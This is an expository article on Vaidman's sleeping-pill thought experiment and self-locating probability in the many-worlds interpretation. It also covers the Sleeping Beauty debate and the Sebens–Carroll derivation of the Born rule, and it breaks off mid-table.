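# Vaidman's sleeping pill and self-locating probability in the many-worlds interpretation

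## The thought experiment and the problem it was meant to solve (1990 to 1998)

Vaidman's sleeping pill is a thought experiment about the meaning of probability in quantum mechanics. Lev Vaidman, a physicist at Tel Aviv University, devised it for the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own world. If all the outcomes occur, it is unclear what the probability of one of them could mean. In Vaidman's story, an observer sleeps through the measurement. Afterwards there is a copy of the observer for each outcome, and each copy wakes in a different place without knowing which copy it is. Vaidman proposes to explain the probability of an outcome through the copies' uncertainty about where they are.

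### One measurement, two worlds

Physicists describe a system by its quantum state. Take a neutron that meets a beam splitter, a device that lets part of the neutron's wave continue in one direction and deflects the rest in another. Afterwards the state is

α|up⟩ + β|down⟩,

where |up⟩ and |down⟩ stand for the two directions of travel. The complex numbers α and β are the amplitudes of the two parts, and their squared magnitudes, |α|² and |β|², add up to 1. Now put a detector, D1, on the upper path and another, D2, on the lower. A neutron moving up would trigger D1, and a neutron moving down would trigger D2. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, is linear: it acts on each part of a sum as if the other part were absent. So the detectors join the sum:

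α|neutron in D1, D1 clicks⟩ + β|neutron in D2, D2 clicks⟩.

An experimenter who looks at the detectors is also a physical system and joins the superposition in the same way. One part of the superposition then contains an experimenter who sees D1 click, the other contains an experimenter who sees D2 click, and neither contains anyone who sees both.

Experimenters always report a single click. Textbook quantum mechanics explains this with an extra postulate that measurement makes the state "collapse" at random to one of its parts. Hugh Everett, who introduced the many-worlds interpretation in 1957, left out that postulate, so both parts remain, each with its own experimenter and its own single click. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026), Vaidman defines a world as all macroscopic objects, from stars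 to grains of sand, in a definite classical state. Each such world, or branch, corresponds to one part of the quantum state of the universe.

In *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, the paper that contains the sleeping pill, Vaidman uses interference to argue for taking the unseen part seriously. His example is the neutron interferometer, in which two mirrors bring the two parts of the wave back together at a second beam splitter. In a properly tuned interferometer every neutron arrives at detector D1, although a single 50/50 beam splitter sends half the neutrons to each detector and one would expect two in a row to do the same. No neutrons arrive at D2 because the part of the wave that went by one mirror reaches it with amplitude −1/2 and the part that went by the other reaches it with +1/2, so the two cancel. If the neutron had taken only one path, there would have been nothing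 to cancel.

The cancellation fails if the neutron carries a record of which mirror it hit. Detectors and people leave such records in the surrounding air and in the light they scatter. Physicists call this spread of records into the environment decoherence. It stops branches with different detector clicks from interfering, so an experimenter in one branch notices nothing of the other.

### Two problems about probability

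In the laboratory, the amplitudes determine how often each outcome occurs. With a beam splitter for which |α|² is 0.1 and |β|² is 0.9, about one neutron in ten ends up in D1. Under the general rule, named after Max Born, the probability of an outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude.

The meaning of the Born rule depends on the theory. If the state collapses, the rule gives the chance that it will jump to a particular part. In Bohmian mechanics, a rival theory in which particles always have definite positions, the rule reflects our ignorance of those positions. Roulette involves the same kind of ignorance. Vaidman (2025) points out in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* that we can believe the details of a spin determine the result and still treat the result as random, because we do not know those details.

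A believer in many worlds can use neither account. Nothing jumps, and an experimenter who knows the amplitudes and the set-up already knows every relevant fact. She cannot even wonder which of the two results will be hers, because she will have two descendants, one for each result. As McQueen and Vaidman write in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability* (2018), "she does not become any one person". This is the incoherence problem. In an earlier revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vaidman credits the name to the philosopher David Wallace and calls the problem arguably the most serious difficulty facing the interpretation.

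Explaining what probability means in the many-worlds interpretation would still leave the values of the probabilities unexplained. Simply counting branches gives the wrong values. Branch counting assigns each of the two branches in the measurement above a probability of one half, whatever their amplitudes. Suppose a hundred neutrons pass through the 10%-90% beam splitter and each possible sequence of clicks has one branch. More than nine in ten of these 2¹⁰⁰ branches contain between forty and sixty clicks in D1, but laboratories record about ten. The quantitative problem is to explain why the probabilities should follow the Born rule rather than branch counting. Vaidman (2022), in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?*, calls this "a separate issue" from the question of meaning, and the sleeping pill addresses only the question of meaning.

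### Not knowing where one is

A traveller falls asleep on a night train and wakes when it has stopped at an unlit platform. She knows when the train stops at every station, but not which station this is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. It is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and it can remain even when one knows what the world is like. She can still assign each possible station a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

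Her uncertainty is not purely self-locating, because she lacks an ordinary fact that a guard on the platform knows. A complete description of the world, including every passenger's position, would tell her where she is. Now suppose that someone copied her, memories included, while she slept, and that the two travellers wake in matching carriages at different stations. The complete description places one traveller at each station, so both can read and accept it without learning which station they are at. Vaidman describes this in a 2025 paper as "subjective uncertainty in a state of complete objective knowledge".

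In the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement affects an observer roughly as the copying affected the traveller. Vaidman proposed that quantum probabilities measure the resulting uncertainty.

### The sleeping neutron

The first version of Vaidman's paper was a preprint, *About Schizophrenic Experiences of The Neutron* (Vaidman 1990). In its abstract, he already introduced a "measure of existence of a world" and said he had resolved some difficulties with probability. The version with the sleeping pill went online in 1996, and *International Studies in the Philosophy of Science* published it in 1998.

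Vaidman's protagonist is a neutron because an experimenter with an interferometer can split a neutron's world in two and rejoin the halves, which nobody can do with a person's world. The experimenter is therefore to the neutron what a god would be to us. For the sake of exposition, Vaidman supposes that the neutron can feel, remember and understand, but he adds that the case for many worlds does not depend on there being sentient neutrons.

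A sentient neutron that doesn't know the many-worlds interpretation has no trouble with probability. It passes through many beam splitters, finds itself sometimes in one detector and sometimes in the other, and gets used to the frequencies. To a neutron that knows the theory, the phrase "the probability for the neutron to be found at D1" seems senseless, because there is no neutron, before or after the beam splitter, for which that probability is |α|². The neutron entering the beam splitter will become two neutrons, one in each detector, and both can say that they went in. Afterwards, the neutron in D1 sees that it is there, so its probability of being there is 1.

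Vaidman supposes that the neutron takes a sleeping pill and sleeps until it reaches a detector. When it wakes inside the detector, before it opens its eyes, there is a fact about which detector it is in, but it does not know that fact. Because it is an expert in quantum mechanics, it can say, "I have a probability |α|² to find myself in D1". The neutron in D2, with its eyes also shut, believes the same thing in the same words.

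An outsider cannot share the neutron's uncertainty, because an outsider tells the two neutrons apart by their locations, and somebody who picks out a neutron as "the one in D1" cannot then wonder whether it is in D1. Only the neutron can refer to itself without first knowing where it is. Vaidman uses the same point to answer the physicist Leslie Ballentine, who argued in 1975 that even with many worlds God still plays dice when deciding which world gets the "me" that I know. Vaidman replies that God could identify that "me" only by the world it is in, so God would have nothing left to decide.

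The last step concerns the neutron before it enters the beam splitter, when it is not uncertain about anything. Its two descendants will have the same credence, and Vaidman treats that credence as the neutron's probability of ending up in D1. (The paper has "ancestors" here, but the sense requires "descendants".) The step works only if the descendants agree, and McQueen and Vaidman explain that they should because they inherit the same dispositions from the same observer. The probability of a future outcome therefore depends on the credences of observers who will exist later, and critics have objected that uncertainty of this kind comes too late to guide a decision made before the measurement.

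Vaidman then remarks that the pill is "hardly necessary". In a typical experiment the detector clicks and the world branches before anyone becomes aware of the result, so the observer's descendants are briefly ignorant of it even without the pill. Without this point, the probabilities might seem to belong only to sedated observers. In *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2001), Vaidman drops the drug and has the observer keep her eyes closed during the measurement. The two sleepers in the neutron story are also in different places. Vaidman doesn't comment on this here, but he came to think it essential, and by 2022 he was calling the pill trick the "only way to introduce ignorance".

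### Two rooms

The human version was in print by 2002, in the first edition of Vaidman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. An experimenter takes a sleeping pill before the measurement. While he sleeps, someone carries him to room A or room B, depending on the result. When he wakes, before he opens his eyes, someone asks him, "In which room are you?" The question has a right answer, which he could find by looking. McQueen and Vaidman later made the rooms identical from the inside, so that he wouldn't know which room he was in even after looking around.

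The experimenter sleeps through the measurement and the transport, perceiving and remembering nothing of either, so his evidence is the same in both branches. He has two descendants because he is moved to a different room in each branch, not because he sleeps. McQueen and Vaidman show this with a different story, about a physics professor and a student. The student measures a particle whose two possible results have Born probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, writes the result in a notebook, and leaves the notebook closed on the professor's desk.

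Suppose the notebook lies parallel to the edge of the desk whatever the result. The professor comes in and sees it. There are now two worlds, since the ink marks differ, but the professor's body may well be in the same state in both. In that case one professor belongs to both worlds, and there is no fact about which one he is in. McQueen and Vaidman call this absent self-location uncertainty. Now suppose the student turns the notebook at an angle for one of the results. The professor splits when he sees it, and each of the two professors is unsure of the result, but only because he does not know the student's code. He could work out the result if he knew the full quantum state, so his uncertainty is "tainted" by ignorance of an ordinary physical fact.

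In the clean case, the notebook lies straight again, and for one of the results the student gently rotates the entire building. There are now two professors in physically different positions who see the same things, and neither can work out which one he is, however much he knows about the quantum state. McQueen and Vaidman regard this as equivalent to the version with two rooms. Because the locations differ, there are two observers and the question of which one he is has an answer, but neither professor can find it because the interiors match.

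### Where the number comes from

Neither story requires the sleeper to assign probability |α|². A neutron that wakes knowing there are two of it, but not which one it is, could just as coherently assign one half. Vaidman gets |α|² from a separate assumption.

Vaidman begins by giving each world a measure of existence, which many other writers call branch weight. It is the squared magnitude of the world's amplitude in the quantum state of the universe. He then assumes that if a world of measure μ splits into several worlds, one of which has measure μᵢ, the probability for an observer to find itself in that one is μᵢ/μ. He calls this the probability postulate. For the neutron, the world in which it reaches D1 has measure μ|α|², and dividing by μ gives |α|², the Born rule probability.

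With the 10%-90% beam splitter, a world of measure μ becomes one of measure 0.1μ, with the neutron in D1, and one of measure 0.9μ, with the neutron in D2. The sleeper's credences should be 0.1 and 0.9. Vaidman's believer in many worlds therefore bets 1:9 on the two detectors, paying up to ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the neutron is in D1, and up to ninety cents for the opposite ticket. A believer in collapse would pay the same prices. Because the postulate uses a ratio of measures, the outcomes of earlier experiments don't affect the credences. If the neutron in the 0.1μ world now meets an even beam splitter, the new worlds have measure 0.05μ each, and an observer's credence in each should be 0.05/0.1, or one half.

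People cannot feel their world's measure of existence. A neutron in a world with a tiny measure moves, weighs and spins like any other, and Vaidman insists that its world is no less real. To show that the measure still does more than set odds, he imagines a "superman" with the technology to make whole human worlds interfere. The superman bets him at even odds that a neutron will end up in D1, the detector with a 10% chance, and promises not to touch the neutron in Vaidman's own world. Normally, Vaidman should accept. But suppose he remembers doing a quantum experiment after the superman arrived and getting a very improbable result. His world then has a small measure, and he has a twin in a world with a much larger measure. The superman could use the twin's world to cancel the part of the wave heading for D2, just as the interferometer does, and be sure to win. If Vaidman's own measure is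 large compared with that of any twins within the superman's reach, the trick cannot work and he should take the bet. Vaidman considered this argument and the treatment of probability through descendants to be the main novelty of the paper.

The measure can also explain the results for the hundred neutrons. More than 99 per cent of it belongs to branches with fewer than twenty clicks in D1, even though these branches are a minute fraction of the total. Branches with fifty clicks also exist, and their inhabitants have no reason to believe quantum theory. The measure explains what laboratories record only if we already assume that credence should follow measure, so this explanation is not an independent argument for the postulate.

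Vaidman did not claim to have derived the Born rule, the quantum law of probability. He agreed with critics of many worlds that the existence of the worlds does not help to derive it, but replied that no other interpretation does better. In 2001 he added that using a postulate does not spoil the argument, because the orthodox theory has a probability postulate too and the hard part was to find something in a many-worlds universe for the postulate to be about. The comparison is fair up to a point, but in a collapse theory the Born rule describes a physical process, while Vaidman's rule specifies how confident observers should be. The 1998 paper gives a sleeper who would prefer to count branches an empirical reason to use Vaidman's rule instead, which is that the postulate fits the frequencies that experimenters in our world have observed.

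## Bets placed before the measurement, and Sleeping Beauty (2001 to 2013)

The sleeping pill gives an observer something to be uncertain about only after the measurement, but people mostly use probability before it. A gambler betting on the outcome of a beam-splitter experiment needs odds while the neutron is still on its way, and Vaidman accepts that she is not yet uncertain about anything at that point.

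The philosophers David Albert and Peter Lewis both object to this use of the descendants' uncertainty. Albert says it "comes too late in the game", and Lewis says it is "in the wrong place to play any role in decision". McQueen and Vaidman quote both objections and answer them together. They reject Albert's assumption that if the descendants are uncertain about something, the observer must have been uncertain about it beforehand. Before the measurement the observer is certain that every result will occur, but she still has a reason to bet as if only one of them will.

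### Betting for one's descendants

Suppose someone offers the experimenter a bet on the same 10%-90% beam splitter before the neutron arrives. The ticket costs eighty cents and pays a dollar in the branch where the neutron ends up in D2. She then takes the pill. Both of her descendants wake with a credence of 0.9 that they are in the D2 branch, so before they look, both value the ticket at ninety cents and are glad to have it for eighty. Since the descendants will collect the winnings and bear the losses, McQueen and Vaidman conclude that it is rational for her to do what they will want and buy the ticket.

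The descendants stop agreeing once they open their eyes. One is then twenty cents richer, and the other is eighty cents poorer and wishes the experimenter had kept her money. A gambler in a collapse theory also risks regret, but she will have only one later self to consider. The many-worlds experimenter knows that both descendants will exist, so she needs a reason to follow the wishes they share before they learn the outcome rather than the conflicting wishes they have afterward.

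Vaidman, and after him the philosopher Hilary Greaves, suggested that an observer may care more about descendants with a greater measure of existence. If the experimenter weights her descendants' interests by 0.9 and 0.1, the ticket is worth buying, because the weighted gain (0.9 × 20 cents) exceeds the weighted loss (0.1 × 80 cents). The difference is ten cents, the same profit a collapse theorist would expect, but the weights no longer express doubt about what will happen. Lewis had complained that it was unclear what numbers assigned before a measurement could represent. McQueen and Vaidman answer that the numbers represent how much the observer cares about each descendant.

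Lewis argued in 2000 that a believer in many worlds should agree to play "quantum Russian roulette", in which a quantum event decides whether the gun fires, provided that death is instantaneous. Vaidman replied that the large measure of the worlds with dead descendants is a good reason not to play. This reason cannot come from ignorance about which branch one is in, because the dead do not wake up and the survivor can be sure of the result. The caring measure must therefore count directly in the decision here.

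It is less clear why anyone should care in this way. The descendant in the 0.1 branch loses the full eighty cents, and that branch is as real as the other. An experimenter who cared equally about both descendants would pay up to fifty cents for either ticket, and nothing in the Schrödinger equation shows that she is mistaken. McQueen and Vaidman say only that the measure "may" lead people to care more.

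Whether such weights are probabilities depends partly on the definition of probability. In *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, Vaidman defines an agent's probability for a fact as the fraction of a dollar the agent would pay to play a game that returns a dollar if the fact is true. Under this definition, prices based on care would count as probabilities, and the sleeping pill would not be needed to explain them. But Vaidman lists care separately, as another reason an agent might bet. In *All is Psi* (2016), he calls probability in the many-worlds interpretation an illusion provided by the measure of existence, and restates his postulate as a rule for betting.

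Probability is needed for weighing evidence as well as for pricing bets. Suppose a hundred neutrons have passed through the beam splitter and the experimenter has not yet read the counter. If she then finds eleven clicks in D1, she should become more confident that |α|² is 0.1 rather than 0.5. That inference depends on her credence about which record she was about to read, not on how much she cared about her descendants. The caring measure is better understood as a rule for decisions, and self-locating credence as the explanation of how results can be evidence. The two agree because Vaidman ties both to the same measure, with a separate assumption for each.

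### Experiments without a blindfold

David Wallace raised a more practical difficulty in 2006. He wrote that in most experiments that test quantum mechanics, the gap between the measurement and the observation "is too short to allow us time to be uncertain". He concluded that Vaidman's probabilities are "somewhat contrived" as a foundation for what we learn from experiments.

McQueen and Vaidman reply that people are uncertain in this way all the time. Someone who reads a paper's method section before its results knows which outcomes were possible and what their amplitudes were, but not which outcome occurred in her own world. Her uncertainty is "tainted", since a full description of the quantum state would remove it, but she can still apply the probability postulate. The example shows that the postulate applies to many people besides drugged experimenters, though it does not cover a physicist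 who watches the detector as it clicks.

For that physicist, McQueen and Vaidman adopt a suggestion that the philosopher Paul Tappenden made in 2011. She need not be uncertain herself. It is enough that she could have worn a blindfold, because she can work out what credence a blindfolded descendant would have and let that guide her. Her probability then rests on a situation that never arises, which is a weaker basis for probability than the sleeper's own uncertainty about the room.

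Vaidman's 2025 paper adds an argument about frequencies. He concedes that his betting postulate does not formally yield the Born rule for most experiments, because they include no stage at which separate, ignorant observers exist. But he finds it implausible that a blindfold could affect the statistics, in particular because that could allow signals faster than light. For example, two distant laboratories could measure pairs of entangled particles whose results always match. If blindfolding the experimenters in one laboratory changed how often each result occurred there, it would also change how often that result occurred in the other, and the experimenters could send messages by putting blindfolds on and taking them off. This is a good reason to expect the same frequencies with and without the blindfold. But the meaning of "probability" for the physicist who watches the detector still depends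 on Tappenden's imagined blindfold.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

While Vaidman was working out his account, philosophers had begun to argue about Sleeping Beauty, another thought experiment with a drugged sleeper, which Adam Elga brought to a wide readership in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

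Elga answered 1/3. If researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, Beauty would wake about 150 times, and only about 50 of those wakings would follow heads. He also gave an argument that does not rely on repetition. The researchers need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday evening. If they tell Beauty that it is Monday before they toss the fair coin, her credence in heads should be 1/2. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as credible as "tails and Monday". "Tails and Monday" is also as credible as "tails and Tuesday", since nothing in her experience favours either day. Her credences in these three possibilities are equal and add up to 1, so each must be 1/3.

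David Lewis (not Peter Lewis, whose argument six years later is discussed below) answered 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin and she should keep her credence of 1/2 in heads. She then splits the other half equally between the two tails wakings, giving each 1/4. Widstam (2020) explains in *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty* that each side can appeal to a respectable principle. Halfers hold that credences should change only in response to relevant new evidence, and thirders hold that a credence about a future toss should match the coin's known chance.

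The halfer's answer has the odd consequence that when Beauty learns it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, accepts 2/3 when the toss takes place on Sunday but holds that the timing matters. If the toss takes place on Monday evening, then when Beauty learns the day, she also learns that the coin has not yet landed, and Zhang holds that only this extra information justifies 1/2.

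Vaidman and Saunders (2001), in *On Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, sided with Elga because they wanted to keep the link between credence and betting. Vaidman's paper of the same year sets out an argument from that joint work. Suppose Beauty sleeps for a hundred years and the researchers repeat the procedure every week, with a new toss each time. She no longer knows which week it is, but every coin is fair, so this should not affect her credence in heads. Over the 5,218 weeks she will wake about 7,827 times, and the current week's coin will show heads at about a third of those wakings. This is hardly different from a case in which the researchers place a coin heads up at 2,609 wakings and tails up at 5,218, in random order. In that case her credence in heads should obviously be 1/3.

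Vaidman also applies the halfer's rule to just two weeks. If Beauty gives each of the four sequences of tosses a credence of 1/4, the sequence with two heads contributes 1/4 to her credence in heads, and the sequence with two tails contributes nothing. Each mixed sequence has three wakings, one of them after heads, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/3. The total is 5/12 instead of 1/2, although adding a second week should not change her credence. A halfer could restore 1/2 by giving the two weeks equal credence, but would then have to give unequal credences to wakings within a single history that Beauty cannot tell apart.

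Betting arguments are less decisive because the fair price depends on how often the bets are settled. If Beauty buys a ticket at every waking that pays a dollar on heads, she breaks even at about thirty-three cents per ticket. If only one ticket counts per toss, she breaks even at fifty cents. A technical report on anthropic decision theory from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute similarly argues that the right decision depends on how much Beauty values the welfare of her other copies. A person could accept all these prices without first deciding what Beauty's credence is.

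### A quantum coin

In a quantum version of Sleeping Beauty, a photon meeting a half-silvered mirror replaces the coin, with reflection counting as heads and transmission as tails. Both results occur, each in a branch with half the original measure. Vaidman noticed that this is almost the same as his sleeping-pill experiment, except that one branch contains two wakings. The probability Beauty should assign to heads depends on how much weight each of those two wakings receives.

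| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each waking gets its branch's full weight | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credence, after dividing by the total of 3/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The two tails wakings share their branch's weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The weights in the last row already add up to 1, so they can serve as credences. Unequal amplitudes make the disagreement sharper. If the heads branch has a weight of 0.1, full weights give heads a credence of 0.1/1.9, or about 5 per cent, while sharing gives 10 per cent, the Born rule value.

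Vaidman uses full weights and gets 1/3. His 1998 postulate alone does not require this, because it gives the probability of finding oneself in a world, which is 1/2 for the heads world. In 2001 he took the additional step of applying the measure to three possibilities within two worlds.

Vaidman had a separate reason for thinking that the quantum version favours thirders. David Lewis objected that Beauty should not change her mind about the coin without learning anything about it. Vaidman replies that, with a quantum coin, "the photon was transmitted" is short for "the photon was transmitted in this world", so her question about the coin is a question about where she is. There was no such question on Sunday, so she had no earlier credence to change. This removes Lewis's objection but does not show that her new credence should be 1/3. Vaidman then extends the thirder answer to ordinary coins,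 because he considers a quantum coin the best possible fair coin. Widstam rejects this extension. He thinks Beauty should be a thirder when both results exist in different branches, but a halfer when she is merely ignorant of a settled fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd.

### Must a believer in many worlds be a halfer?

In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), Peter Lewis used the comparison to argue against the many-worlds interpretation. He begins with a version that has no coin toss, in which Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday in between. Her experience branches as a quantum observer's does. Sunday's Beauty is continuous with both the Monday and the Tuesday Beauty, neither of whom remembers the other, and when she wakes she does not know which of them she is. But on Sunday she is certain that she will wake on both days, whereas many-worlds theorists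 tell an observer to act before a measurement as if only one result will occur.

Lewis sees no good reason to treat branches and days differently. If observers should treat branches as Beauty treats days, they can't use the Born rule before the measurement, and quantum mechanics no longer gives its predictions. The alternative is that Beauty should treat days as observers treat branches, which means she must act as if a second coin decides between Monday and Tuesday. Together with the original coin, this makes two tosses with one waking in every case, so her credence in heads is clearly 1/2. A many-worlds theorist must therefore be a halfer. Since most philosophers who had written on the problem were thirders, Lewis's result was a challenge to the interpretation.

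Papineau and Durà-Vilà (2009), in *A thirder and an Everettian*, reply that a measurement produces two branches with one result in each, whereas both of Beauty's wakings after tails are in the same branch. Many-worlds theorists assign fractional credences in advance only where the future branches, so they can say that Beauty is certain to wake on both days after tails and answer 1/3 for the same reasons as anyone else.

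Papineau and Durà-Vilà add that Vaidman's version of the theory may be more vulnerable than others. If an observer's probabilities before a measurement come from the later ignorance of her descendants, then Beauty, who will be just as ignorant when she wakes, should apparently be unsure on Sunday whether she will wake on Monday. They consider that absurd, and say that if Vaidman's account implies it, "so much the worse for Vaidman's account". In a later reply to Lewis, they support their reading with Vaidman's 1998 remark that the earlier self can assign probabilities "according to the ignorance probability of each of his descendants".

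The argument from the descendants' interests avoids this result. Suppose Beauty will certainly wake on both days, and on Sunday she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar on Monday. She should pay almost a dollar for it, because money she receives on Monday will still be hers on Tuesday. But a dollar that one descendant wins in the D1 branch never reaches the descendant in the D2 branch. The later selves' interests therefore justify paying only a fraction of a dollar for a ticket that pays in one branch, but not for a ticket that pays on one day, even though the later selves are equally ignorant in both cases. The result is a problem for Vaidman's account only if the earlier self simply adopts the later selves' credences.

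In *The measure of existence of a quantum world*, Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013) gave Vaidman's own answer to Lewis and again arrived at 1/3. Zhang sets out their calculation. On each of the two days, the quantum state has a heads part and a tails part with equal amplitudes, which makes four possibilities of equal measure. Beauty is asleep in one of them, heads on Tuesday, so when she finds herself awake she rules it out and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. On this view, the comparison with two tosses fails because a second quantum toss would split the tails branch and leave each waking with a measure of 1/4. Nothing splits that branch in the original experiment, so each of its wakings has a measure of 1/2.

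Zhang objects that the squared amplitude gives the probability of a world, not of an event within it. On this view, there is only one split, the heads world has probability 1/2, and the state needs no second normalisation. But rescaling the remaining probabilities after ruling out a possibility is ordinary practice in probability theory. The doubtful step is the earlier one of counting "asleep on Tuesday" as a situation in which Beauty might have found herself. A halfer who rejects that step has no possibility to rule out. The physicist Sean Carroll, who worked on the problem with Charles Sebens, also divides each observer's weight by the sum of all the weights in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014).

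### Days and branches

Uncertainty about the day and uncertainty about the branch are both self-locating, but a measurement divides the measure of existence and the passage of time does not. The tails branch has a measure of 1/2 on both Monday and Tuesday. Its two wakings also belong to one life, so events at the first can affect the second, for example by leaving Beauty with money, a note or a bruise.

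For these reasons Vaidman's 2025 paper compares an observer after a measurement to Dr. Evil rather than to Sleeping Beauty. In the Dr. Evil story, which is also Elga's, Dr. Evil is on the moon and a duplicate with the same experiences is on Earth, so neither can tell whether he is the original or the copy. The two exist at the same time in different places, like the sleepers in Vaidman's two rooms. Each of those sleepers also wakes only once, so it makes no difference whether each waking gets its branch's full weight or the weight is divided among the branch's wakings. With the 10%-90% beam splitter, thirders and halfers who accept Vaidman's measure both assign credences of 0.1 and 0.9.

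## Sebens and Carroll's derivation, and whether an observer splits before looking (2014 to 2018)

Vaidman's sleepers are uncertain because someone drugged them and carried them to different rooms. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll thought that anyone who observes a quantum measurement has the same uncertainty without being drugged or moved. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), they also tried to derive the Born rule, which Vaidman had taken as a postulate, from a principle of rational credence.

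### The moment before looking

Their observer, Alice, measures the spin of a particle, a property for which the measurement has two possible results, up and down. A detector registers the result, and decoherence spreads records of it into the surroundings, so the world has branched. Alice has not looked yet. If the two amplitudes are equal, the state is now

√(1/2)|Alice ready⟩|detector up⟩|surroundings up⟩ + √(1/2)|Alice ready⟩|detector down⟩|surroundings down⟩.

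Alice's state is the same in both terms because the result has not yet affected her. Sebens and Carroll take the formula to describe two Alices, one in each branch. Each can know the complete quantum state and still wonder whether the detector in front of her shows "up" or "down".

Sebens and Carroll argue that every realistic measurement includes an interval after the observer, Alice, has branched and before she knows the result. A detector at room temperature decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the eyes of someone looking directly at a quantum system would decohere about as quickly, while a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought. Alice may not have time to form a credence before she sees the result, but Sebens and Carroll hold that there is still a fact about what her credence ought to have been. She can work it out later and use it to judge the evidence.

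### Indifference and branch counting

Elga had already proposed a rule for such cases in his discussion of Dr. Evil. Under his indifference principle, someone who knows that there are N copies of her, all with the same evidence, should have a credence of 1/N that she is any particular one of them. Dr. Evil should therefore have a credence of one half that he is on the moon. If there is one Alice in each branch, the principle implies branch counting.

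Sebens and Carroll test indifference, the rule that gives each branch equal credence, on an experiment with two stages. First, Alice's detector measures a particle with equal amplitudes for up and down. If the result is up, a second device measures another particle, also with equal amplitudes, and her colleague Bob reads the result. If the first result is down, the second device does nothing. Alice looks at neither device. After the first stage there are two branches, so indifference gives her a credence of 1/2 in down. After the second there are two branches where her particle was up, each with amplitude 1/2, and one where it was down, with amplitude √(1/2), so indifference lowers her credence in down to 1/3. The Born rule gives 1/2 at both times. If indifference were the right rule for branches, ordinary laboratory statistics would refute the many-worlds interpretation.

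Defenders of many worlds often reply that branches cannot be counted because decoherence does not produce a definite number. Sebens and Carroll agree that the number is usually indefinite, but a rule that is hard to apply in real cases may still be correct in idealised ones, where it gives a clear answer.

Wallace had objected instead that Alice's credences are inconsistent over time, which a bookmaker could exploit. After the first stage he offers her a bet that wins $15 on down and loses $15 on up, and after the second a bet that wins $10 on up and loses $20 on down. Each bet seems fair to her when he offers it, but together they cost her $5 in every branch. Sebens and Carroll answer that a bookmaker could do the same to Dr. Evil. Before the duplication, Dr. Evil would accept a bet that pays him $100 and costs his duplicate $300. Afterwards, both men would consider it fair to bet $200 at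 even odds on being the duplicate. Together, the two bets leave each man $100 poorer. Anyone who accepts indifference for Dr. Evil must tolerate such losses, so they can't be a reason to reject branch counting.

Sebens and Carroll's own objection is simpler. Nothing happens to Alice, her particle or her detector between the two stages. Only Bob's part of the experiment changes, which gives her no reason to change her mind about what her own detector shows.

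### The Epistemic Separability Principle

They turn this complaint into a general rule, the Epistemic Separability Principle. When several observers have identical experiences, an observer's credence in being a particular one of them should not depend on the state of the environment, meaning everything outside the places where that observer might be. Events on Neptune should not affect Dr. Evil's credence that he is on the moon, unless another duplicate of him is made there.

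In the quantum version, Alice's credence about what her detector shows may depend only on the reduced density matrix of Alice and the detector. A reduced density matrix describes one part of a larger quantum system, with the rest averaged out. For the state above it is

½|ready, up⟩⟨ready, up| + ½|ready, down⟩⟨ready, down|.

Each term gives a possible state of Alice and her detector, multiplied by its squared amplitude. Decoherence has removed the cross terms between up and down. Bob's measurement leaves this matrix unchanged, so Alice's credence in down must stay the same through both stages.

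### Deriving the Born rule

The principle also fixes what that credence should be. Suppose there is a second display, which Alice has not looked at either. An engineer can wire it to show a heart for up and a diamond for down, or the reverse. Leaving out the rest of the environment, the two possible states are

wiring 1: √(1/2)|ready⟩|up⟩|♥⟩ + √(1/2)|ready⟩|down⟩|♦⟩

wiring 2: √(1/2)|ready⟩|up⟩|♦⟩ + √(1/2)|ready⟩|down⟩|♥⟩.

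If we count the display as part of the environment, Alice and the detector have the same reduced density matrix under both wirings, so her credence in down must be the same under both. We can equally well count the detector as part of the environment and ask about the display. Alice and the display also have the same matrix under both wirings, so her credence in a heart must be the same too. But the heart is in the up branch under wiring 1 and in the down branch under wiring 2. Therefore

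P₁(up) = P₁(♥) = P₂(♥) = P₂(down) = P₁(down),

and each result gets a credence of 1/2.

Branch counting gives the same answer, but this argument depends on the amplitudes. If the squared amplitudes were 0.1 and 0.9, rewiring the display would change the heart's weight from one to the other. Alice and the display would then have a different matrix, so the principle would no longer apply.

If the amplitudes are instead √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, a change in the environment alone can divide the up branch into two equal parts, each with amplitude √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). There are now three branches of equal amplitude, but the matrix for Alice and her detector still has weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so her credence in up must stay the same. Sebens and Carroll add two displays and again compare two wirings.

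| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring A | up, ♦, ♣ | up, ♥, ♠ | down, ♥, ♣ |
| Wiring B | up, ♥, ♣ | up, ♥, ♣ | down, ♦, ♠ |

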